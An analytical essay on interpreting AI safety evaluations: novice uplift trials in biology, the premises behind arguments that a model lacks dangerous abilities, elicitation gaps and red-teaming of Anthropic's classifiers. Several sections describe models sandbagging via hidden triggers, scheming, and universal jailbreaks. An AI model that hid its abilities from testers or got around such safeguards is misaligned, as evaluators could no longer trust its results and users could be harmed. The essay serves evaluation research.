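Each position has a weakness. A demonstration test can miss a real danger, so a company that waits for a positive result may act too late. Miotti and Wasil ideally want developers to prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They concede that no developer can do this yet, so their rule, read strictly, would stop every advanced model. They suggest that broader risk assessments could be used in practice instead, but these would have to rely partly on the same capability tests, with the same limits.

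I think the two arguments conflict less directly than they appear to. Righetti's is largely a forecast of what evidence decision-makers will demand before they accept heavy costs. Someone can believe that forecast and still think the burden of proof should fall on developers.

### What the trials found

Researchers have since run trials that resemble parts of Righetti's gold standard. These trials measure *uplift*, which is how much access to an AI model increases what people can do, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Benchmarks of a model working alone lack that comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

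*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an early pilot study, asked employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to do a routine experiment with bacteria, a kind of work they had never done. It used the phrase "real uplift" only for cases where AI makes a novice competent at the task, which is a much higher bar than helping them do somewhat better. The study had at most ten participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

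The largest laboratory trial, the one CSIS cited, had 153 participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

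*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered only work that people can do at a computer. Its 57 novices worked on questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In a third study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans in four fields, including biology. Some had help from an unreleased Amazon model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

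| Trial | Participants and groups | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices: 77 with AI and the internet, 76 with the internet only | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices: 47 with or without AI throughout, 10 alternating between the two | Accuracy on eight computer-based benchmarks | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
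| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 non-experts: 49 with AI, 45 without, 45 first without and then with | Expert ratings of written plans | No material uplift, by a yes-or-no criterion |

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. This is a large relative uplift, but the novices were still well short of competence, getting most of the work wrong even with AI.

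Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same rating improved in both comparisons, between groups and between each person's first and second drafts. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. Reporting results this way shows whether an effect met the threshold, but gives readers less information than an interval estimate would.

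### How high scores and small uplift can both be true

A benchmark measures what a model can do, but not how much it helps a person who already has the internet, which is what an uplift trial measures. A model can give excellent answers that people could have found without it. In the Amazon study, experts judged 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans, 68% of the radiological plans and 19% of the biological plans to be at expert level, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. After Amazon added mitigations, the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds when retested.

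In the computer-based trial, participants with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the other, a long virology problem, they scored 0.534 and those without AI scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the AI's advantage.

People also fail to get everything they could out of a model. On most of the benchmarks with relevant data, the best model working alone beat novices who could use several models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

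AI can perform one step of a task perfectly and still barely raise a novice's chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a novice with internet access has a 90% chance of completing the first step, 30% the second and 20% the third. The chance of completing all three is 5.4%. If AI makes the first step certain and doesn't help with the others, that chance rises only to 6%. A test of the first step alone would show perfect performance, but a trial of the whole task would need thousands of participants to detect any difference.

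Something like this may have happened in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. When the tasks were broken into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step but one. Very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

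Finally, a null result can mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Few participants did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect.

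After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks of the trial in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the better guide to the size of the effect and suggests a modest benefit, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

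The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The trials are consistent with this, but they also differed in many other ways, including their participants and how long the work took.

### Other routes to the harm

The component row of the table assumes that the harm requires the model to have the skill. This is false if someone can get around the model's lack of it. Suppose a model is poor at diagnosing failed experiments, but its user has a friend with a biology degree who is good at it. The assumption then has to be "if D, then C or E", where E is help from elsewhere, so a low score on C does not rule out D.

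Novices' clumsiness in the laboratory may offer less protection than people assume. One reader of Righetti's article, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, thought that an attacker could pay somebody to teach the basics under the pretext of a training course. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

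Machines might also supply the missing skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. Such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built and stocked AutoDNA and repaired some of its faults, and the published work didn't measure how much it would help a novice.

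The objection holds against anyone who treats a low score on one component as ruling out the harm altogether. But a low score can still rule out the routes that depend on the model for that skill, leaving testers to examine the others. Alternative routes also don't make a high score more alarming, because a model adds less risk if the skill is easy to get elsewhere.

### From the laboratory to an attack

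A different objection to demonstration tests is that a laboratory leaves out many of the obstacles a person would face in carrying out an attack. Hong and colleagues did not ask participants to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they split the work into separate tasks. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study, so the experts' ratings of feasibility were predictions. Even Righetti's gold standard would use volunteers, who do not intend to hurt anyone and do not have to avoid the police.

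A high score on a dangerous-capability test can establish an ability, but a claim about attacks needs further premises. For example, if AI raises the chance of laboratory success from 5% to 15%, but only one attacker in ten sets up a working laboratory without being caught, overall success rises from 0.5% to 1.5% of those who try. The increase is one percentage point instead of ten, though success is still three times as likely as it was without AI. The number of people who try is still unknown.

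Laboratory results can still change estimates of the wider risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the 2025 trial, then looked at how learning the outcome changed their views on biological risk. According to METR, the outcome surprised most experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

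Laboratory conditions can also make the task harder than it would be for an attacker. Participants in the 2025 trial could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. A determined group could take a year and divide the work among people with different skills. METR accepts that we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI contributes in the real world.

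### How quickly a null result ages

A null result applies to the models that people used in the trial and may not hold for later ones. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and it would like to see new trials about every six months.

How much the improvement since then matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better advice might change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials, a step that requires only a computer.

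In the original coding, 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials had asked for the right ones, and 12 of those 56 (about 21%) succeeded. That made laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several candidates, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials with a suitable method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were worse at handling badly written questions.

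A new trial with current models could therefore find more uplift, though the reanalysis does not show that it would. The 41% is an upper estimate, since some people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, and the reanalysis covers only part of a longer process.

### Positive results as lower bounds

A positive result stays reliable for longer than a negative one, because a model that has solved a problem once had the ability to solve it under those conditions, and no later failure changes that. A genuine success therefore sets a *lower bound* on what the model, or a person using it, can do with the tools, time and help that the test allowed. Better prompts or more practised users may achieve more.

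The lower bound a success sets on a model's capability may be low. If a model succeeds once in 100 independent attempts, its success rate is certainly above zero, but the lowest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, is 5%. A score also sets no lower bound on skill if it comes from reading the answers. Some participants in the computer-based trial found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online.

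A lower bound on ability is also different from a lower bound on uplift. In the laboratory trial, four novices with AI completed the core tasks, so novices with AI can do them, but five novices without AI completed them too. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups extends well below 1, so the trial does not establish that AI helped anyone finish. In the computer-based trial, the interval for the odds ratio begins at 2.63, so the 2025 models probably multiplied those novices' odds of a correct answer on those tasks by at least that much.

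## When a low score is taken to show that a model is safe

An *inability argument* concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual version, in which developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model does badly, they assume that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and that they can deploy it. The low score is only one part of this argument, and the other parts are easy to leave unstated.

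### The five premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into six steps. The version below merges some of these and treats deliberate underperformance separately:

1. The threat models, which describe how someone or something could cause the harm, cover every serious route to it.
2. Each route requires the model to have at least one of the tested skills, at a level that would earn a high score.
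3. The testers' elicitation, meaning their effort to bring out the model's best performance, matched what a determined user could achieve.
4. The model did not sandbag, which means underperform on purpose.
5. Nothing that people add later, such as new tools, fine-tuning or other AI systems, will close the gap.

Suppose that all five premises are true, that the model scored low on every tested skill, and that someone uses it to cause the harm. This person must have taken one of the listed routes (premise 1), so the model supplied a tested skill at a high level (premise 2). The skill did not come from anything added later (premise 5), so a determined user could have brought it out on the day of the test. The testers tried as hard as such a user would (premise 3) and the model did not hold back (premise 4), so it would have scored high on that skill, which contradicts its low score. Given all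 five premises, then, a low score on every tested skill is sufficient to conclude that the model cannot cause the harm.

Each step of this proof uses a different premise. If any one premise is false, the harm is possible even if the other four are true. The model may still be harmless, but the low score does not prove it.

Nobody can be certain of any of the premises. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. A developer who wants 99% confidence from this argument alone needs to be about 99.8% sure of each premise.

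### Covering the routes and testing the right skills

Testers have the best chance of covering every serious route when the danger is a human attacker, because they need to find only the routes that the attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers who work with outside experts may be able to justify the claim that they have found them all. A state with a large budget is harder to match than an amateur. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some routes, and ask developers to argue instead that their testers are competitive with the likely attackers.

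A model acting on its own might find a route to catastrophe that no human has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also by Barnett and Thiergart, gives the example of a language model that is trained on genomic data and spots biological threats that people miss. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well the model plans, since a poor planner is unlikely to devise a new route. This defence is weaker now than it was in 2024. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) uses as tests.

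Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers write down and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Some developers now write them down. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models. Stating the claim makes it easier for readers to dispute, but isn't evidence that it is true.

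As with any component test, Premise 2 fails if a model can succeed without the tested skill. One illustrative proxy in *Safety Cases* is whether a model can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. This stands in for the ability to survive and make money on the internet, but a model that can't open an account might earn money another way. A better proxy would be something every version of the plan needs, such as keeping control of a computer to run on.

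Errors in marking can also make premise 2 false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The model met all five criteria for only one virus out of ten. Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not, and it plans to drop the test.

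### Better tools and more computing time

Premise 3 fails most visibly when a change in *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, greatly raises the model's score without retraining. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

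Later comparisons have found smaller but still large gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a software engineering benchmark's problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. On *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17% when they ran in their developers' own agent software without the benchmark's scaffolding. With the full scaffolding, the five best models completed between 53% and 63%. Between 39% and 65% of the runs without scaffolding ended within three steps, because the agents didn't know what tools they had.

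Some evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on the choice of scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects figures from several sources in which GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on its scaffolding, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the *ClawsBench* results show that a test can still badly underestimate a 2026 model if it leaves out information that a user would supply.

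Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. They usually limit the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, because tokens cost money. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference in hacking tests, because most models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the security company Irregular in which newer models performed better with limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an attacker could easily afford.

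McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then measured the effect in other fields. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than published tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
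| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. Someone who can't recognise the correct answer would gain less from the extra attempts, but a hacker usually can, because an exploit either works or doesn't.

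The HealthBench result supports the inability argument. All six models had levelled off within the usual limit, which gives the testers some reason to think that they measured the best each model can do. But this is evidence about only one method of elicitation, and a different scaffold might still raise the scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models had levelled off and others had not. The small gain on TerminalBench is not reassuring, because the extended limit was only slightly higher than the top of the usual range and all six models were still improving when they reached it. All ten models that AISI tried on a set of 71 hacking challenges were also still improving, even at 50 million tokens.

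The best defence of premise 3 is that developers can give testers advantages that attackers lack. Testers can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, or use a "helpful-only" version that its developer has not trained to refuse. If these testers still get a low score, an outsider with ordinary access will probably do no better. The defence depends on keeping the model's weights secret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that once the weights are public or stolen, attackers have essentially the same advantages as the testers.

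### Models that underperform on purpose

Elicitation by prompts and tools may not help if the model is holding back. Researchers had shown by 2024 that models could do this. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could underperform selectively when told to, and Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed selectively as part of spontaneous scheming.

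In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two small teams at AISI and its partners against each other to see whether testers would notice sandbagging. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, was a large model that imitated a much smaller one unless its instructions began with a secret string of symbols. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces rather than two. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to raise false suspicions.

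The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had the weights of all five and, for comparison, a weaker model that it knew was honest. In the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly, as a sandbagger. It called Cedar, which was also sandbagging, "the only model that should be deployed", and it suspected all three honest models.

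In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples. It now caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but it became less suspicious of Oak, so it got two out of five right. The team ran out of time before fine-tuning any model on the hacking tasks. Later analysis indicated that this fine-tuning would probably have exposed Oak.

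These results damage inability arguments less than the low scores suggest. Such an argument depends only on the model's true ability, which testers can measure without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that task. It sometimes improved honest models too, which made sandbagging harder for the blue team to detect. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because a user with access to fine-tuning could get the same higher score.

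Taylor and colleagues had trained the two models to underperform. A model that sandbags because of its own goals might resist fine-tuning better. Examples from other kinds of tasks did not restore performance, so testers need a correct demonstration of the task they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply one for an ability that humans don't have. The study also had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often testers would miss a sandbagging model.

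On multiple-choice tests, an easier check is to compare the score with chance. Guessing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,000, so a model with such a score has probably recognised correct answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, would also escape this check.

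A method that catches one sandbagging model may miss another. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) notes that researchers usually test a detector by building a single sandbagging model and checking how well the detector distinguishes it from an honest one. This test measures the detector's sensitivity to one kind of sandbagging, and someone who knows how the detector works can train a model to sandbag in a different way.

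Underperformance can make a test misleading even when it isn't strategic. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the risky biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested, which is a larger problem for alignment audits.

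### Changes after the test

How long premise 5 has to hold depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If the weights are secure, the developer can watch for better scaffolding, repeat the tests when it appears, and withdraw the model if it has become dangerous. The premise then has to hold only until the next round of tests. If the developer publishes the weights, the premise has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, against every tool and fine-tuning method that people invent in that time.

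Clymer and colleagues add that a model might learn during use. For example, a model that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors could work out steps that it could not produce when the developer tested it. Users can also combine models. If one model is good at finding security flaws and another at writing code to exploit them, each might do badly on a test that requires both skills, but a user with both models could complete the task.

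### A score of 10% on hard hacking tasks

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 hard hacking tasks, with a limit of two million tokens per attempt, and solves 10. Experts have judged that a model would need to score at least 50% before it could carry out a serious attack. If all five premises hold, this model can't carry one out. The table shows what happens to that conclusion when one premise is false.

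| False premise | What might be the case | What remains of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Routes | The attacker uses the model to write messages that trick employees into giving away passwords | The model can't carry out a technical break-in |
| 2. Skills | The tasks require finding new flaws, but the target has left old ones unrepaired | The model can't break into well-maintained systems |
| 3. Elicitation | An attacker allows the model 50 million tokens | The model can't carry out the attack on a small budget |
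| 4. Sandbagging | The model could solve 70 of the tasks and hides it | Nothing, because 10% is only a lower bound |
| 5. Later changes | Someone publishes better scaffolding six months later | The model could not carry out the attack at the time of the test |

How much a false premise matters depends on how far the model's score of 10% is below the danger level of 50%. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit in its hacking tests added about the same number of percentage points to scores. If this model gained three points per doubling, a limit of 50 million tokens would raise its score to about 24%, still well below 50%. Reaching 50% would take more than 13 doublings, or about 10,000 times the original limit, if the trend continued that far. But if the experts had set the danger level at 20%, the higher limit alone would have taken the model past it.

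The score of 10% could also mean either that the model solves 10 of the 100 tasks every time and the other 90 never, or that it has a 10% chance of solving each task. In the second case, an attacker who makes 30 independent attempts at any one task has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, at a cost of $300 if each attempt costs $10. Testers can separate the two cases by repeating each task. After five attempts at every task, the first model would have solved only 10 different tasks, while the second would have solved about 41.

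The same distinction matters when better scaffolding raises a score. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) separates gains that make a model more reliable at tasks it can already do from gains that let it do new ones. A patient attacker can get much of the first kind by retrying, so evidence of the second kind does more to weaken the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability.

### Margins of safety

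Developers can strengthen the argument by showing a *margin of safety*, the gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can't break into a practice system with a well-known flaw, even with hints, then somewhat better scaffolding is unlikely to let it break into a bank's computer systems.

A wide margin on one test protects mainly against modest errors in premises 3 and 5. It doesn't protect against a route to harm that nobody tested, and a model that sandbags can fake a wide margin. A model that is weak at everything, however, is unlikely to devise a new route to harm or hide its abilities convincingly. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely write a coherent page. All five premises are easy to believe for such a model, and a few simple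 tests justify more confidence in its safety than elaborate safeguards would for a stronger model.

They therefore rate arguments from dangerous-capability tests as practical and potentially strong, but weak in scalability, meaning that they stop working for more capable models. A system that could do half of all paid intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself financially online. Once a model has such an ability, better testing can't support an argument that it lacks it.

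The argument weakens before that point, as scores approach the threshold. If a model scores 60 points below the threshold, an unnoticed elicitation gap of 12 points doesn't change the conclusion, but if it scores 10 points below, the same gap reverses it. Attackers also have more reason to close the gap when a model is near the threshold, where testers have the least room for error. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a skilled group has little use for a model that is worse than its own members, but may invest heavily in one that offers new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper.

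Margins can also disappear quickly from one model to the next. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. It later put the doubling time at about half that, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the new trend. If the danger begins at 16-hour tasks and current models manage two-hour tasks, the margin is three doublings, which would take two years at the older rate and about one year at the newer.

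A developer who cites a low score as a reason to train a larger model must therefore also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can currently justify this assumption, because the warning signs and the dangerous ability might appear together.

### Where developers still use the argument

In 2024 the argument was well supported. Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested that existing systems could not develop biological weapons by themselves or escape to an unmonitored server. The argument began to weaken in 2025, first in biology. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for stronger protection, so it released the model with that protection.

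By late 2026, whether inability can support a model's general release depends on the risk. In cybersecurity, it no longer does so for the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, and says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that safeguards in cybersecurity and biology make Fable 5.2 suitable for all users. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI (2026) has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

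Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 argues that the model is below one threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't argue this for another. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and relies on safeguards against that risk. For new weapons, it concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need. It concludes this even though the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks that Anthropic uses as a warning sign, above the mark of 0.80.

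That second conclusion rests on a narrow margin. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2, and nobody has yet given a model a 4. In chemistry, two experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), while a third gave it a 0. The experts therefore differed by three points, while the higher ratings were only one point below the top of the scale. Anthropic also points to specific weaknesses, including few original ideas and mistakes that take expertise to catch, and these are better evidence than the ratings alone. It has still restricted access to the model's more advanced biology skills, so that safety in this area doesn't depend only on the model's inability.

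Evaluators now rely most on the argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability when they assess the automation of AI research. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff, and in September it said the same of Mythos 5.1. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic also relies partly on inability in its case about misaligned models, which begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Mythos 5.1 showed somewhat stronger covert abilities than earlier models, though Anthropic did not think that this raised the risk.

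Some safeguards also depend partly on what a model can't do. When a filter blocks a risky biology request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology and less able to help a malicious user.

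## What it means when red-teamers fail to break a safeguard

When a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to rely on safeguards, and its main evidence for them is usually red-teaming. Developers tend to argue that a safeguard holds because skilled attackers tried for N hours and found no reliable way through. This argument extends the result of one test to every attack that anyone might try.

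### What the claim leaves open

The claim that red-teamers spent a thousand hours without breaking a safeguard can describe very different tests. The attackers may be specialists or beginners. They may know how the safeguard works and be told which attempts came close, or they may have only a chat window. A thousand hours may mean one person working for six months or 500 people trying for two hours each. The version they attacked may also differ from the one released to the public.

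Testers also have to decide what counts as a break. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Many jailbreaks produce one bad answer and then stop working, but a *universal jailbreak* works on most requests in a whole field, such as chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that amateurs need a universal jailbreak because they have many questions and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, and so a 0.6% chance of getting all the answers for ten steps. The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes the attacker has no other source of help, so it probably understates the danger of partial breaks.

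Jailbreaking a model can also make its answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under another. Someone who gets past the filter may therefore get much weaker answers, though the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one would lower the score less.

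"The safeguard holds" is a universal claim that no attack of the relevant kind gets through. One successful attack refutes it, but failed attacks can't prove it because they cover only what the testers thought of. Failed attacks are stronger evidence when the test is more sensitive, meaning that the same testers would have broken a weak safeguard more often.

### Anthropic's bounty programme and public challenge

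Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block material that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a version of the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could revise a submission after hearing which answers had qualified.

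Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying to break the safeguard, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

The result depends heavily on the threshold Anthropic chose. Nine reports gave qualifying answers to more than six of the ten questions, so if the rule had required half the detail on *most* questions, there would have been nine breaks instead of none. Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers exploited the automatic grading and would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores imply. That is plausible, but it means that the test's outcome depended on unreliable grading.

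One red-teaming report seemed to answer every question. Anthropic traced this to an implementation error that let a little more text through after the filter had flagged an answer, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but it counts as a break if the claim is about the system people were using.

Which version the red-teamers attacked matters even more. They attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a product a company could sell. A filter that refused everything would never be broken. Anthropic then built an improved filter that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a set of prepared jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it. But the red-teamers had not attacked the improved filter, and a test with prepared attempts doesn't show whether attackers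 could adapt to it.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge with eight questions. By the company's account, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

The safeguards passed the first test and failed the second, but they may have been about equally hard to break both times. If red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at random, on average once in 3,700 hours of attack, a 4,720-hour test would still find none 28% of the time.

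### Effort to first break

If the same level of security can produce either a pass or a break, it makes more sense to report how much work a break takes than whether red-teamers found one. Safe ratings work this way. A safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of expert attack with hand and power tools. A longer attack might still open it, so the owner needs to know whether guards would arrive within half an hour.

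The rule of three works for hours of attack as well as for trials. If breaks turn up at random, 4,720 hours without one are reasonably compatible with any average time to a break above about 1,600 hours. If a thousand people each spend ten hours attacking the released system, they would find about six breaks at an average of 1,600 hours per break, and a single one posted online could let others get past the safeguard.

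Hours spread across many red-teamers are also not interchangeable with hours from one. Active participants in the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype averaged about 26 hours each, so their total doesn't show what a single expert would find in the third month of work.

Cunningham and colleagues reported red-teaming effort directly for a series of later filters. They counted a weakness as high-risk if an attack got qualifying answers to more than five of eight questions, and a break as universal if the attack got qualifying answers to all eight.

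| Filter | Attack queries | High-risk weaknesses | Per million queries | Universal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | about 19 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | about 9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version of the same, much cheaper to run | 569,000 | 5 | about 9 | None in the bounty programme |

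The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and red-teamers found no universal break in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Its refusal rate is an important improvement on the prototype's because it is low enough for a company to accept.

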